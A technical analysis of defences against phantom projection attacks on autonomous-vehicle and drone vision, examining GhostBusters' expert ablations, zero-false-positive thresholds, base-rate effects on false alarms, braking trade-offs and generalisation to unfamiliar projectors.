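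A compromise is to pass on each expert's score. *EyeDAS* (Levy, Nassi and colleagues, 2022), a later check from the same university, does this to distinguish real people, animals and vehicles from pictures of them on billboards. Its four experts are fixed formulas, not trained networks. Each measures how much one property of the cropped picture (blur, sharpness, colour or edges) changes between frames 200 ms apart. A real object and its background should change more than a flat picture does. A set of small decision trees then combines the four scores. This design needs few examples. Levy and colleagues trained it on 220, while GhostBusters, which has to learn its embeddings from data, took about a hundred times as many images. PhaDe, a more recent check for phantoms, combines its parts with an attention mechanism.

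### Why the experts learn separately

The group trained each expert separately and then trained the combiner on their embeddings. One reason may be that the context expert learns from places with and without a sign, whereas the other experts learn from signs labelled real or phantom.

The group says it used several experts because it expected a single network to rely on brightness and learn little else. A projected sign at night is often much brighter than a painted one, so brightness alone separates many of the examples. A network that relied on it would do badly on phantoms of ordinary brightness, and an attacker would have to get only the brightness right to fool it.

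The arithmetic of training makes this plausible. With the usual loss function for two classes, the size of the correction that the network receives from one example is:

correction = |p − y|

Here p is the network's estimated probability that the object is a phantom, and y is 1 for a phantom and 0 for a real object. An untrained network gives p = 0.5 for a phantom, so the correction is 0.5. Once the network has learned to use brightness, p might be 0.98 and the correction 0.02, which is 25 times smaller. This leaves little training signal for learning about brick lines or missing posts. A separately trained expert starts with a correction of 0.5, however well the other experts do.

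The separation is incomplete, though. The surface expert's colour crop contains all the brightness information that the light expert receives, so the surface expert can use it too. The context and depth experts overlap less with the others, because the blank hides most or all of the sign from the context expert, and the depth expert receives only movement.

Training in two stages also has a drawback. Networks usually do better on images they were trained on, so a combiner that learns from embeddings of those same images may rely too heavily on an expert. A common precaution is to train the combiner on images that were not used to train the experts.

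The patent application apparently uses "test" loosely for all the footage, since it describes the group as using 80% of "the test images" for training. So when it describes the combiner as learning from vectors that came from "the test data", it probably doesn't mean the images held out for testing. Training the combiner on those would have made the test results worthless.

### The training and test images

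The group used a dashcam to film real signs while driving around city streets at night. It then projected 40 kinds of traffic sign onto nine surfaces in one area of the city and filmed these phantoms with a dashcam while driving past. A published sign detector based on Faster R-CNN found and cropped the signs in both sets of videos.

The group used 20,432 of the resulting 25,540 images for training and 5,108 for testing. The context expert had a separate set of 20,658 images with blanked-out centres. Each training run made 25 passes through the images.

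The 25,540 images contain far fewer independent examples, because they are video frames. If a car drives past a sign and the sign stays in view for three seconds, a camera recording 30 frames per second captures 90 nearly identical images. If every pass had lasted that long, all the images would have come from fewer than 300 passes. If frames from one pass ended up in both the training and the test set, the test would have been easy, because the networks would already have seen nearly identical images.

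The group guarded against this by including some phantoms on surfaces absent from the training set. The main score pools them with phantoms on familiar surfaces, so it does not show how well the check did on the new surfaces.

The real signs and the phantoms also came from different drives, so the networks could have used differences between the drives, such as street lighting, to tell them apart instead of features of the projections. Recording both on the same streets on the same night would reduce this risk.

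The footage also limits how widely the results apply. The patent application claims protection for checks on traffic lights, vehicles, pedestrians and obstacles, but the experiment tested only traffic signs. It took place at night, when projections are strongest, and used only projected phantoms.

The group suggests that others collecting such data mount a projector on the roof of the car, because the phantom then stays at a fixed position in the video, which makes labelling easy, and the car can project onto many surfaces in one drive. But this would distort the depth cue. A phantom from an attacker's roadside projector moves across the image with the wall it is projected on, whereas one from a projector on the car stays still while the wall moves. A depth expert trained on such footage could learn that a motionless sign is a phantom, which would not help it detect projections from the roadside.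 The group describes its own phantom footage as drives past projections, so the problem mainly affects people who follow the suggestion.

### What each expert contributed

With all four experts, GhostBusters flagged 99.4% of the phantoms in the test set (a TPR of 0.994) at a threshold that wrongly flagged no real sign. Nassi and colleagues give this as their main result. The group also trained versions with fewer experts, a procedure called an ablation study. The patent application lists the TPR for every combination, again with the FPR on the test set at zero:

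| Other experts | Without depth | With depth |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.150 |
| Context | 0.049 | 0.725 |
| Surface | 0.796 | 0.990 |
| Light | unclear | 0.985 |
| Context and surface | 0.986 | 0.987 |
| Context and light | 0.221 | 0.987 |
| Surface and light | 0 (uncertain) | 0.993 |
| Context, surface and light | 0.667 | 0.994 |

Two entries are doubtful. The light-only figure appears as "0.0.17", which could mean 0.017 or 0.17. The zero for surface and light may be a real result or a missing value.

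Surface is the only expert that does well alone. Context alone detects about one phantom in 20, presumably because a projected sign can appear where a real one might stand. Yet weak experts can do well together. Light alone detects at most 17% of the phantoms, whichever way the misprint is read, and depth alone detects 15%, but together they detect 98.5%.

Depth is also the only expert that improves every combination it is added to. Removing it from the full committee lowers the TPR from 0.994 to 0.667. Removing surface or light lowers it only to 0.987, and removing context lowers it only to 0.993.

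The group concludes that each aspect makes a distinct contribution, but the results in the table offer little support for this in the case of context. The gap between the best three experts and all four is 0.001, which would be about five images even if every test image showed a phantom. Since neighbouring frames are similar, those images could come from a single pass. Context might still help with phantoms in stranger places, such as a stop sign on a tree, but the difference is too small to establish that.

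### Why an extra expert can lower the score

Adding one expert to a smaller group lowers the TPR in four of the 28 possible cases. Two of the four depend on the doubtful zero. In the other two, adding context to surface and depth lowers the TPR slightly, from 0.990 to 0.987, and adding light to context and surface lowers it from 0.986 to 0.667.

This is odd at first sight, because a combiner can learn to ignore an expert that doesn't help. The likeliest explanation lies in the way the score works. To keep the FPR at zero, the threshold has to be higher than the score of every real sign in the test set. The TPR is then:

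TPR at zero FPR = share of phantoms that score higher than the highest-scoring real sign

The result therefore depends on the one real sign that looks most like a phantom. In the earlier example of four phantoms and five real objects, the TPR at zero FPR was 0.50, but it would have been 1.00 without the real object that scored 0.70.

Something similar may have happened when the group added the light expert. A single real sign with unusual lighting, perhaps one that reflected the headlights strongly, could have received a high score and pushed the threshold above the scores of a third of the phantoms. This is an inference from the definition of the score, since the table does not identify the sign or show how many real signs had high scores.

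Levy and colleagues found the same pattern with entirely different experts. Their paper counts real objects as positives, so its rates have to be reversed to match the terms used here. The percentages imply that the test contained 42 flat pictures. At a threshold that misjudged no real object, the combinations caught the following numbers of them:

| Experts in EyeDAS | Flat pictures caught, of 42 |
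|---|---|
| Any one expert | 0 |
| Blur and sharpness | 17 |
| Blur, sharpness and edges | 0 |
| Blur and colour | 28 |
| Blur, colour and edges | 21 |
| Blur, sharpness and colour | 37 |
| All four | 41 |

With the threshold set so that no real object was misjudged, adding the edge expert to blur and sharpness reduced the number of flat pictures caught from 17 to none. At the ordinary threshold of 0.5, the same three experts caught all 42 flat pictures but misjudged 5% of the real objects. At least one real object must have scored as flat as, or flatter than, every flat picture, so any threshold that passed it would also pass all of them. A TPR of zero for surface and light in GhostBusters could therefore be correct.

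The GhostBusters experts may also have learned their training images too closely and given the combiner misleading outputs. This could have contributed to the drops, but it isn't needed to explain the pattern, because the drops also occur in *EyeDAS*, whose experts learn nothing from the training images.

With the context, surface and light experts, the January 2020 version of GhostBusters had an AUC of 0.99, but in the ablation the same three experts had a TPR of only 0.667 at zero FPR. Both results could be correct even on the same data, because one unusual real sign among thousands can sharply lower the TPR at zero FPR while barely affecting the AUC.

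For this reason, the table is unreliable for judging small differences between combinations. Training each version ten times with different random starting values, and testing it on different groups of drives, would show how much the scores vary by chance. A gap of 0.327 for depth might remain, while a gap of 0.001 for context could easily change sign.

### Compared with one network

The group also trained a single convolutional network to do the whole task from the cropped image. The patent application reports a TPR of 0.906 at zero FPR for this network, while a 2023 article by the group reports 0.976. Both report 0.994 for the committee.

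If the lower of these figures is right, the single network misses 9.4% of phantoms, nearly 16 times the committee's 0.6%; if the higher is right, it misses 2.4%, or four times as many as the committee. The discrepancy could come from a second training run, given how strongly this score depends on one real sign, but the group does not explain it. In either case, the committee and several pairs of experts, such as surface and depth, do better than the single network.

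That still doesn't show that the gain comes from splitting the task among experts. The single network received a crop of the detected object, while the committee also received the surroundings and the movement between two frames. A fairer comparison would give one network the colour crop, the surroundings and the optical flow together. If it still scored below 0.994, the advantage would more clearly come from training the experts separately.

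The surface expert, which receives much the same picture as the single network, scored 0.796 alone, 0.986 with context and 0.990 with depth. Much of the committee's lead over the single network may therefore come from the extra information.

The scores also cast some doubt on the expectation that a single network would rely on brightness alone. Light alone reached at most 0.17, while the single network reached at least 0.906, so the network had probably learned something else from the crop. It may still have depended too much on brightness. Dimming the phantoms to the level of real signs and measuring how far the network's TPR falls would test this. The group also expected a committee to be harder to deceive deliberately, and examined this separately with white-box attacks.

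Levy and colleagues report a much larger gap. They took three large image networks trained by other researchers (VGG16, VGG19 and ResNet50) and retrained the final layers on the same 220 examples. At a threshold that misjudged no real object, these networks caught 5, 4 and 0 of the 42 flat pictures, while the committee caught 41. The networks had only one frame each, while the committee compared two. But a version with a single expert that compared the two raw frames directly caught none at that threshold, so the second frame was not enough by itself. The features that the four experts extract seem to matter too, at least when examples are scarce. GhostBusters had far more training data, which may be why its single network came much closer to the committee.

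### What disagreement among the experts means

The group reports that at least one expert disagreed with the others on 90% of the samples, and that disagreement was most frequent with all four experts in the committee. The group sees this as a sign of a good committee, whose members examine the object from different perspectives. Some disagreement is necessary, because four experts that always gave the same answer would be no better than one.

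But the full committee could hardly have had a lower disagreement rate than a smaller one. With yes-or-no answers, the rate can only rise or stay the same as experts are added, because if three already disagree about an object, a fourth cannot make them agree.

A high rate can also be a sign of weak experts. When two experts give opposite answers about the same object, one of them is wrong. If that happens for 90% of the images, the four experts' error rates must add up to at least 90%, which is an average of 22.5% each. Four coins would disagree almost as often:

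chance of disagreement = 1 − 2 × 0.5⁴ = 87.5%

By contrast, four experts that were each right 95% of the time and made mistakes independently would disagree on only about 19% of the images. So the 90% figure suggests that some of the experts are often wrong at the threshold the group used. The combiner can still do well because it uses the embeddings and can learn when to rely on each expert.

*EyeDAS* tests more directly whether disagreement is a useful measure, and shows that two groups of experts can disagree about equally often but perform very differently. For each object, Levy and colleagues used Shapley values, a standard method, to calculate how far each expert's score moved the combiner's result towards "real" or "flat". They counted a disagreement when at least one expert moved the result towards "real" and at least one moved it towards "flat". At the threshold where no real object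 was misjudged, the blur, sharpness and colour experts disagreed on 67.6% of the real objects and caught 37 of the 42 flat pictures, while the sharpness, colour and edge experts disagreed on 67.4% and caught none.

The patent application gives a few examples in which the combiner was right despite a single expert's mistake. In one, the context expert classified a real sign as a phantom, while the light expert classified it correctly. In another, the light expert classified a phantom as a real sign, while the surface expert classified it correctly. The combiner was right both times, so it does not simply follow whichever expert detects a phantom. These chosen examples cannot show how often the combiner corrects such mistakes. It would be more informative to count how often it is right when most of its experts are wrong.

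### Speed and size

GhostBusters has about one million parameters, the numbers that a network learns. VGG19, a well-known image network, has more than a hundred times as many. Most of GhostBusters' parameters are probably in one step of each expert. If the filters cover 3×3 pixels and the picture shrinks once more to 16×16 after the third layer, each expert reduces 16,384 values to 16. That step takes about 262,000 parameters per expert, or 1.05 million for all four, which fits the reported total.

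The group timed the system on an NVIDIA 2080 Ti, a graphics card for desktop computers. The system processed 100 batches of 500 signs at an average of 1.2 ms per sign, or about 838 signs per second, and used about 35% of the card's capacity. Dividing 35% by 838 gives the group's figure of 0.04% per sign.

These are measurements of throughput. A batch of 500 signs takes about 0.6 seconds, or 1.2 ms per sign, but a graphics card works most efficiently when it processes many pictures at once. A car usually has only a few signs in view and needs each verdict quickly, so the delay for one sign could be longer than 1.2 ms. The computer in a car may also be slower than a desktop card, and it has to run the object detector and other software at the same time. Even if a verdict took ten times as long, or 12 ms, it would still be ready before the next frame of a 30-frames-per-second camera, which arrives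 after 33 ms.

For a split-second phantom, waiting for a second frame may matter more than computing time. When a phantom has just appeared, it is not in the previous frame, so the depth expert's optical flow has nothing to match. The system would have to wait one more frame for a usable flow picture, and a car at 100 km/h covers about 0.9 m in that time. *EyeDAS* waits longer because its frames are 200 ms apart. Levy and colleagues measured 19 ms of computing per frame on an ordinary desktop processor and put the total time to a decision at about 220 ms, in which the same car would travel about 6 m.

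## False alarms and what the car does with a verdict

After GhostBusters scores an object, the car's software still has to determine whether to react to it. A missed phantom usually leads to needless braking. A false alarm is more dangerous because it can make the car ignore a real stop sign or pedestrian.

In *Methods for Detecting Phantom Projection Attacks Against Computer Vision Algorithms*, the Ben-Gurion group argues that even a small false positive rate could make the check impractical if the car then failed to avoid a real obstacle. The group therefore chose its threshold to keep this rate low, accepting that more phantoms would get through.

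The harm from rejecting a real object or accepting a phantom depends on the object. If the check rejects a real speed-limit sign, a device that only informs the driver may show an outdated limit. If it rejects a real pedestrian, someone may die. Accepting a phantom doesn't always make a car brake, since a fake 90 km/h sign could make it speed up.

### How much harm needless braking does

Complaints about production cars give some idea of how serious a missed phantom is. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, spent four years investigating Teslas that slowed for no visible reason, and closed the case in June 2026. NHTSA (2026) counts about 25,900 reports for 695,000 cars, or one for every 27 cars, and no crashes or injuries. Drivers typically described losing 10 to 20 mph within one to three seconds at highway speed, often in sunshine with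 shadows on the road. Most overrode the car by pressing the accelerator.

Tesla released two software updates aimed at the problem in early 2022. NHTSA recorded 45 incidents in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three in the first half of 2026. The fall may overstate the improvement, because complaints also rose and fell with publicity about the investigation and a recall. NHTSA added that it had closed the case without concluding that the cars had no defect.

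Those Teslas were slowing under cruise control. Emergency braking can be much harder, and some complaints about Honda's system involve crashes. NHTSA (2024) counts 47 crashes and 93 injury incidents that may be related to needless emergency braking in Honda CR-Vs and Accords. Of the 1,294 consumer complaints to NHTSA, 31 (2.4%) alleged a crash, though owners are probably more likely to report a crash than a harmless jolt. Honda won a jury trial over the system after arguing that no such system can be perfect, according to *Honda Wins Phantom Braking Lawsuit Trial*. In July 2026, American Honda announced new braking software for some of the same models (*Product Update*, 2026).

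An authenticity check for camera images would not prevent every false alarm. Land Line's *Paccar recall gives automatic emergency braking skeptics fresh ammo* describes a recall of more than 6,000 lorries in November 2026. Their radar software used the wrong mounting position, so the lorries could brake for slow or stationary objects in the next lane. The Ben-Gurion group trained GhostBusters on projected signs, and the results do not show whether it would reject a shadow that a detector classifies as an obstacle.

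Emergency braking also sometimes fails to stop cars for real obstacles. In November 2026, NHTSA proposed giving carmakers two more years, until September 2031 for the large ones, to meet a stricter braking standard. Preliminary tests had shown that cars from model year 2025 did not consistently avoid collisions at high speed or in low light, according to NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*. Projections are strongest in low light, so the check would matter most in conditions where cars already do not reliably stop for real obstacles. The agency has asked for data on needless braking and its risks, which would help quantify the harm from a missed phantom.

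### Deriving the threshold from the costs

Let B be the harm from braking for a phantom and R the harm from rejecting a real object. Suppose the chance that a particular object is a phantom is q. Accepting the object then has an expected harm of q × B, and rejecting it has an expected harm of (1 − q) × R. Rejecting it is better only if:

q > R ÷ (R + B)

If accepting a phantom and rejecting a real object are equally harmful, the car should reject anything that is more likely than not to be a phantom. If rejecting a real object is 100 times as harmful, the car should reject an object only when q, the probability that it is a phantom, exceeds 100 ÷ 101, or about 99%.

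The score from a neural network is not the same as q, because the network learned from a set of images with far more phantoms than a real road has. Bayes' rule corrects for this. If half the training images showed phantoms and the scores are accurate for that mixture, then:

q ÷ (1 − q) = [score ÷ (1 − score)] × [π ÷ (1 − π)]

Here π is the share of phantoms among the objects the car detects. If π is one in a million, a score of 0.999 corresponds to a q of only 0.1%, and even a score of 0.999999 corresponds to 50%. A q of 99% would require a score of about 0.99999999. No test on a few thousand images can establish whether a network's scores are accurate at that level.

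The same costs give a rule for choosing a threshold from the measured error rates. The expected harm per detected object is:

harm = π × (1 − TPR) × B + (1 − π) × FPR × R

Lowering the threshold catches more phantoms but also rejects more real objects. It reduces the expected harm only while the gain in TPR divided by the rise in FPR is greater than (R ÷ B) × (1 − π) ÷ π. In the earlier example of four phantoms and five real objects, the best of the three thresholds when R equals B is 0.35, which catches every phantom and rejects one real object. When R is 100 times B, the best is 0.75, which catches only half the phantoms but rejects no real objects.

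Requiring an FPR of zero treats R as so large that no number of intercepted phantoms could justify rejecting one real object. But a designer can apply this requirement only to the real objects in a test set, which won't include every object the car will meet.

### What an FPR of zero means

The false positive rate of zero that Nassi and colleagues report is partly a result of choosing the threshold on the test set itself. Even a useless check would have a rate of zero if its threshold were set above the highest score of any real sign in the test. The achievement is that 99.4% of the phantoms still scored above the threshold.

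New real signs may score higher than any in the test. Suppose the test contained n independent real signs and the threshold is just above their highest score. The next real sign is as likely as any of the others to have the highest of the n + 1 scores, so its chance of causing a false alarm is 1 ÷ (n + 1).

If none of n independent signs causes a false alarm, the 95% upper bound on the true FPR is about 3 ÷ n, which statisticians call the rule of three. This is because the chance of seeing no false alarms when the true FPR is p is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3 ÷ n. The rule normally assumes a threshold chosen in advance, but it also holds here. The true FPR can be above p only if all n signs scored below the level that a share p of real signs exceeds, and the chance of that is again (1 − p)ⁿ.

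The group gives a total of 5,108 test images for real and projected signs together. The bound therefore depends on how many of these images showed real signs, and on how many separate signs they showed:

| Assumption about the test set | Independent real signs | Expected FPR | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every image shows a different real sign | 5,108 | 0.02% | 0.06% |
| Half the images show real signs, all different | 2,554 | 0.04% | 0.12% |
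| Half show real signs, with 90 frames of each | 28 | 3.4% | 10% |

The first row is impossible, because some of the images showed phantoms. The percentages in the last row are the chance that a new sign causes a false alarm in at least one frame. The true figure probably lies between the last two rows, but it could be higher for signs unlike those in the test, such as electronic signs or signs seen in daylight or snow.

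A better test would set the threshold on one group of drives and measure the FPR on others. Showing with 95% confidence that the FPR is below 0.01% would require about 30,000 independent real signs with no false alarms.

### Why most alarms could be false

Even an FPR of 0.01% may be too high if phantoms are rare. Suppose a car detects a million objects and one is a phantom. With a TPR of 0.994, the check flags 0.994 phantoms on average. It also flags 0.01% of the 999,999 real objects, which is 100. The share of alarms that are true is:

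0.994 ÷ (0.994 + 100) = 1.0%

The result depends almost entirely on the FPR:

| FPR | False alarms per million objects | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50,000 | 0.002% |
| 0.06% | 600 | 0.17% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 1.0% |
| 0.0001% | 1 | 50% |

The 5% in the first row is the false positive rate of PercepGuard, a check based on how objects move. At a false positive rate of 0.01%, a car that checks 1,000 objects a day has one false alarm every ten days on average, and a million such cars have 100,000 a day.

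If the car ignores every flagged object, the check prevents more harm than it causes only if π × TPR × B is greater than (1 − π) × FPR × R, where π is the share of objects that are phantoms, B is the harm avoided by ignoring a phantom, and R is the harm caused by ignoring a real object. If one object in a million is a phantom and R is 100 times B, the FPR has to be below about one in 100 million, even with a perfect TPR. Demonstrating that would require testing the check on about 300 million independent real objects without an error.

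Nobody has measured how common phantoms are on public roads, so one in a million is only an illustration. An average rate could also hide places where phantoms are common. If an attacker has taken over a billboard, a large share of the signs that cars detect on it may be phantoms, and nearly all alarms there would be true. A car with a map of billboards could use a lower alarm threshold for signs on them and a higher one elsewhere.

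### Checking only urgent objects

The group suggests that a car could run the check on every object or only on urgent ones, for example when a collision with a person seems imminent. Checking only urgent objects greatly reduces false alarms. Suppose 100 of the million real objects are urgent, and the phantom is urgent too because it is meant to make the car react. With an FPR of 0.01%, the check then produces on average 0.01 false alarms and 0.994 true ones, so 99% of alarms are true.

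Checking only urgent objects removes the alarms about distant signs and people on the pavement, where a mistake might have done little harm. But the car still rejects just as many urgent real objects, so the expected number of rejected pedestrians in its path stays at 0.01. If R is 100 times B, the harm from those rejections (0.01 × 100 = 1) slightly exceeds the harm that the check prevents (0.994), even though almost every alarm is true.

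The FPR may also be higher for urgent objects. A pedestrian who steps out from behind a parked van at night appears suddenly and only in part, and the camera may not have had time to record several clear frames. If the FPR for such cases is 1%, the check produces as many false alarms as true ones. A test that pools all real objects could easily miss the higher rate, because so few of them are urgent.

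### Combining verdicts from several frames

A car could also reject an object only if the check flags it in more than one frame. For two frames, each with a false alarm rate of p, the chance that the check flags a real object in both is:

p² + ρ × p × (1 − p)

The correlation ρ is 0 if the errors are independent, and 1 if the check always makes the same error in both frames. With p at 0.01% and independent errors, the combined rate is one in 100 million. With a correlation of 0.5, it is about one in 20,000, or 5,000 times as high. In the base-rate example, the share of true alarms would rise to about 99% with independent errors, but only to about 2% with a correlation of 0.5.

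False alarms are probably highly correlated between consecutive frames because the frames show almost the same picture. A real sign with leaf-shaped shadows on it looks odd in every frame until the car or the shadows move. If half of all false alarms come from signs that look fake in every frame, extra frames can't reduce the false positive rate by more than half.

Frames taken farther apart are more useful, because the surface, light and depth cues all change as the car approaches. But collecting them takes longer, and a car at 100 km/h covers 2.8 m in a tenth of a second and 14 m in half a second.

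### The test with seven sign detectors

The group also measured how much GhostBusters would protect existing sign detectors. Without it, seven detectors accepted between 81.2% and 99.7% of the phantoms. The group then added GhostBusters and used two thresholds, the default of 0.5 and one tuned for each detector to give a false positive rate of zero.

The paper gives two figures for the attack success rate with the check in place, and they do not agree. One is a fall to 0.01%, and the other is a fall from about 90% to less than 1% on average. The second figure fits the other results. A true positive rate (TPR) of 0.994 means that 0.6% of phantoms pass the check. If the check misses phantoms equally often whether or not a detector accepts them, the success rate should be between 0.006 × 81.2% and 0.006 × 99.7%, or roughly 0.5% to 0.6%.

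The test set is also too small for any single detector to have a rate of 0.01%, because one image out of 5,108 is already 0.02%, and it would be a larger share if only the phantoms were counted. Somebody likely wrote the fraction 0.01, which equals 1%, as 0.01%, so "less than 1%" is the safer figure.

The miss rate is per image, but an attack lasts for many frames. A 500 ms phantom appears in 15 frames of a 30-frames-per-second camera. If the check has a 0.6% chance of missing the phantom in each frame and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one frame gets through is 1 − 0.994¹⁵, or 8.6%. If the errors are perfectly correlated, the chance remains 0.6%. A car that remembers a sign after accepting it once should combine the verdicts from these frames before it stores the sign, because one accepted frame could otherwise override 14 rejections.

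### What the car can do with a verdict

GhostBusters is designed to pass either a yes-or-no verdict or a likelihood to the car's decision software, which then chooses an action using rules that the group does not specify. A likelihood is more useful because the software can apply different thresholds to a speed-limit sign and a pedestrian.

Ignoring a flagged object gives the most protection against phantoms but turns every false alarm into a possible accident. A gentler response can limit the damage from both kinds of mistake. Suppose the harms are as follows, on a scale where full braking for a phantom counts as 1:

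| Response | Harm if the object is a phantom | Harm if the object is real |
|---|---|---|
| Brake as usual | 1 | 0 |
| Slow gently and keep checking | 0.1 | 5 |
| Ignore the object | 0 | 100 |

With these numbers, the car should brake as usual if q is below about 85%, slow gently if q is between 85% and 99.9%, and ignore the object only if q is above 99.9%. Without the option to slow gently, it would ignore the object if q were 99% or higher.

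A car at 50 km/h that brakes at 8 m/s² stops in 12.1 m. If it waits half a second before braking, it needs 19.0 m. If it brakes gently, at 2 m/s², during that half second, it needs 17.1 m, and it has lost less than 4 km/h if the object turns out to be a phantom. The Tesla drivers typically reported losing much more speed than that. But gentle braking recovers only part of the distance lost by waiting, so it is a poor response to a pedestrian 15 m away.

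Warning the driver does little harm if the driver is attentive, and it suits a device that only displays signs. But if 99 of 100 phantom warnings are about real objects, drivers will probably learn to ignore them. Drivers can also correct needless braking more easily than a failure to brake. The Tesla drivers felt their cars slow down and pressed the accelerator. A driver whose car has wrongly rejected a pedestrian as a phantom feels nothing unusual, and has to notice the person and brake without help.

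Waiting for more frames has little downside while the object is far away. If a pedestrian is 30 m ahead, the car in the example can continue at 50 km/h for about 1.3 seconds before it has to brake fully, so the check gets 38 more frames. A split-second phantom would disappear in that time. If the object is still there when it is only 12 m away, the car can brake unless the evidence for a phantom is overwhelming. If an object first appears 12 m ahead, the car has no time to wait and must brake based on the detector's output alone.

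## Phantoms unlike those in the training data

The error rates for GhostBusters come from traffic signs that the Ben-Gurion group projected onto nine surfaces at night. An attacker may use a different projector, a screen, printed paper or paint. If GhostBusters learned only what the group's phantoms look like, it could miss phantoms made in these ways.

### A possible shortcut in the footage

In machine learning, a shortcut is a clue that separates the classes in a data set but has nothing to do with the task. The group filmed real signs around the city but phantoms only in the area where it projected them. If the street lamps in that area gave a yellower light, a network could have labelled every yellowish sign a phantom and scored well.

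A shortcut like this would make the check miss phantoms and flag real signs elsewhere. Suppose the check flags 994 of 1,000 phantoms, 600 because of brick lines and other traces of projection and 394 because of the yellow light. Under white lamps, it would miss those 394, and the TPR would fall from 0.994 to 0.60. The FPR would also rise, because real signs under yellow lamps would look like phantoms. The group could not have found this problem in its test, because the test images came from the same drives as the training images.

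Some experts are more exposed to this problem than others. The context expert learned from places with and without signs, so recognising the projection area did not help it in training. But the combiner learned from the two sets of drives, and it could use any information about the place in the context embedding. The surface and light experts receive a tight crop, which removes most of the street but not the effect of its lighting. The light expert's low TPR of at most 0.17 suggests that brightness alone was not enough to tell the two sets of drives apart. The surface expert, which also receives colour, reached a TPR of 0.796, and some of that could come from the colour of the street lamps.

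According to *Methods for Detecting Phantom Projection Attacks Against Computer Vision Algorithms*, the group added phantoms on unfamiliar surfaces to the test set to reduce bias. This guards against a network that memorises the walls in its training images, but not against one that relies on cues from the area, the night or the projector, because these were probably the same for all nine surfaces.

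Nine surfaces are also very few. If a check catches every phantom on n randomly chosen new surfaces, the 95% upper bound on the share of surfaces that would defeat it is:

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

The bound is 78% with two new surfaces and 63% with three. Even if the group had trained nine versions of the check, each with a different surface left out, and all had succeeded, the bound would be about 28%.

Mounting a projector on the roof of the car, which the group recommends for other reasons, would help more. The car could then film real signs and phantoms on the same streets in one drive, so the two sets of images would not differ in place or night. But the group filmed its own phantoms differently, so the suggestion does not make its published results more reliable.

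Besides affecting optical flow, a roof-mounted projector creates new shortcuts. An image projected from a point looks undistorted from that point, however slanted or lumpy the wall, so the phantom would look nearly undistorted to the camera close by. It would also stay the same size in the frame as the car approached, because the picture on the wall would shrink in proportion to the car's distance from it. A phantom from a roadside projector can look skewed, and it grows in the frame as the car approaches.

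A simple test would be to film real signs in the projection area with the projector off and count the false alarms. If the check flags many more real signs there than on other streets, it has probably learned to recognise the area.

### Unfamiliar projectors

Researchers at Waseda University in Japan tested how well a phantom detector for drones works with projectors it was not trained on (Oyama, Iijima and Mori, 2022). In field experiments, they demonstrated a phantom attack on a small Tello drone that follows people using the object detector YOLOv3. They also trained a neural network to classify detected objects as real or projected, and tested it with various screens, walls and projectors. The network had an AUC of 0.996, and at a threshold of 0.158 it missed 1.2% of the phantoms and wrongly flagged 2.6% of the real objects.

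An FPR of 2.6% would be far too high for a car that ignores flagged objects, but it may be acceptable for a drone, which might only lose track of the person it is following.

The group's follow-up, *マボロシオロシ*, reports that a classifier of this kind does worse when the projector is of a type missing from the training data. Using the Fourier transform of the picture as input greatly reduced the drop. The Fourier transform describes a picture as a sum of wave patterns, from broad changes in brightness to fine detail. For a picture that is M pixels wide and N pixels high, with brightness f(x, y):

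F(u, v) = Σ f(x, y) × e^(−2πi(ux/M + vy/N))

The sum runs over all pixels, and the magnitude of F(u, v) is the strength of the pattern that repeats u times across the picture and v times down it. The transform adds no information, but it can make some clues easier to learn. If the picture shifts sideways and wraps around at the edge, the strengths stay the same, so the network doesn't have to learn a clue separately for each position. Brightening the picture multiplies all the strengths by the same factor, which may make bright and dim projectors look more alike.

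The projector's pixel grid is unlikely to be the clue at driving distances. If a projector spreads 1,280 pixels over a picture 1 m wide, a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels can resolve the grid only from within about 0.4 m. Blur is a more plausible clue because it weakens the fine patterns, but rain and motion blur also weaken them on real signs. A digital billboard with lights 10 mm apart has a coarser grid, which the same camera could resolve from 5 m. A network trained on blurry projections might therefore not recognise a billboard's pattern.

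Kim, Shin and Jo (2022) also used frequency in *Adversarial Example Detection Based on Improved GhostBusters*. Their version, F-GhostBusters, adds it to the original ensemble's features.

Oyama, Iijima and Mori presented a fuller system, DeGhost, at the IEEE European Symposium on Security and Privacy (2024). According to Waseda University's *A paper got accepted!*, they first measured how often projections deceived drones from various distances and angles. They ran one set of experiments on a DJI Mavic Air without knowledge of its detector, and another on a Tello with YOLOv3, which they knew in full. They then tested DeGhost on several surfaces and with several object detectors.

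The Waseda experiments included a drone that follows people, whereas GhostBusters was tested only on signs. But a drone can hover close to a projection, while a moving car has to classify a smaller, less detailed image. The results support using frequency to detect phantoms from unfamiliar projectors, but they do not measure the error rate for cars.

### PhaDe

PhaDe is a check for autonomous vehicles that tries to cope with unfamiliar display devices through the way it is trained. The design by Lin, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *PhaDe*, works as follows:

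1. The software constructs two types of image that bring out differences between phantoms and real objects.
2. The network extracts features from both types.
3. Self-attention fuses these features, and the network uses the result to classify the object.
4. During training, two additional losses align the features of images from different display devices.

Lin and colleagues criticise the way earlier checks fused their features. GhostBusters joins its embeddings end to end. If the next layer only computes a weighted sum, each feature has the same weight for every object. Self-attention calculates new weights for each object. In its standard form, the weight that feature i gives to feature j is:

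weight = softmax(qᵢ · kⱼ ÷ √d)

The network computes the lists of numbers qᵢ and kⱼ from the two features, and d is the length of each list. The softmax function turns the scores for all the features into positive weights that add up to 1. If two features have scores of 2 and 0, their weights are 88% and 12%. If both scores are 0 for another object, each weight is 50%. The network can therefore rely less on a feature for objects where that feature is uninformative. GhostBusters' combiner could learn something similar if it has several layers, so attention may only make this easier to learn.

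The alignment losses discourage the network from learning features that only identify the device. A common loss of this kind measures the squared distance between the average features of two devices:

alignment loss = ‖μ_A − μ_B‖²

If the average features are (2.0, 5.0) for a projector and (2.2, 1.0) for a television, the loss is 0.04 + 16 = 16.04. Almost all of the loss comes from the second feature, so training pushes the network to change that feature or rely on it less.

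This can also remove useful clues. Brick lines can show through a projection but not through a television picture, so alignment may make the network rely less on them. The check could then do slightly worse on projections but better on a device it was not trained on.

PhaDe reached an accuracy of 98.80% on familiar devices and detected 94.03% of phantoms on unfamiliar ones. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because accuracy also includes how well PhaDe classified real objects. If half the test images showed phantoms, PhaDe would have missed at most 2.4% of phantoms on familiar devices. It missed 5.97% on unfamiliar ones, so its miss rate there would be at least about 2.5 times as high.

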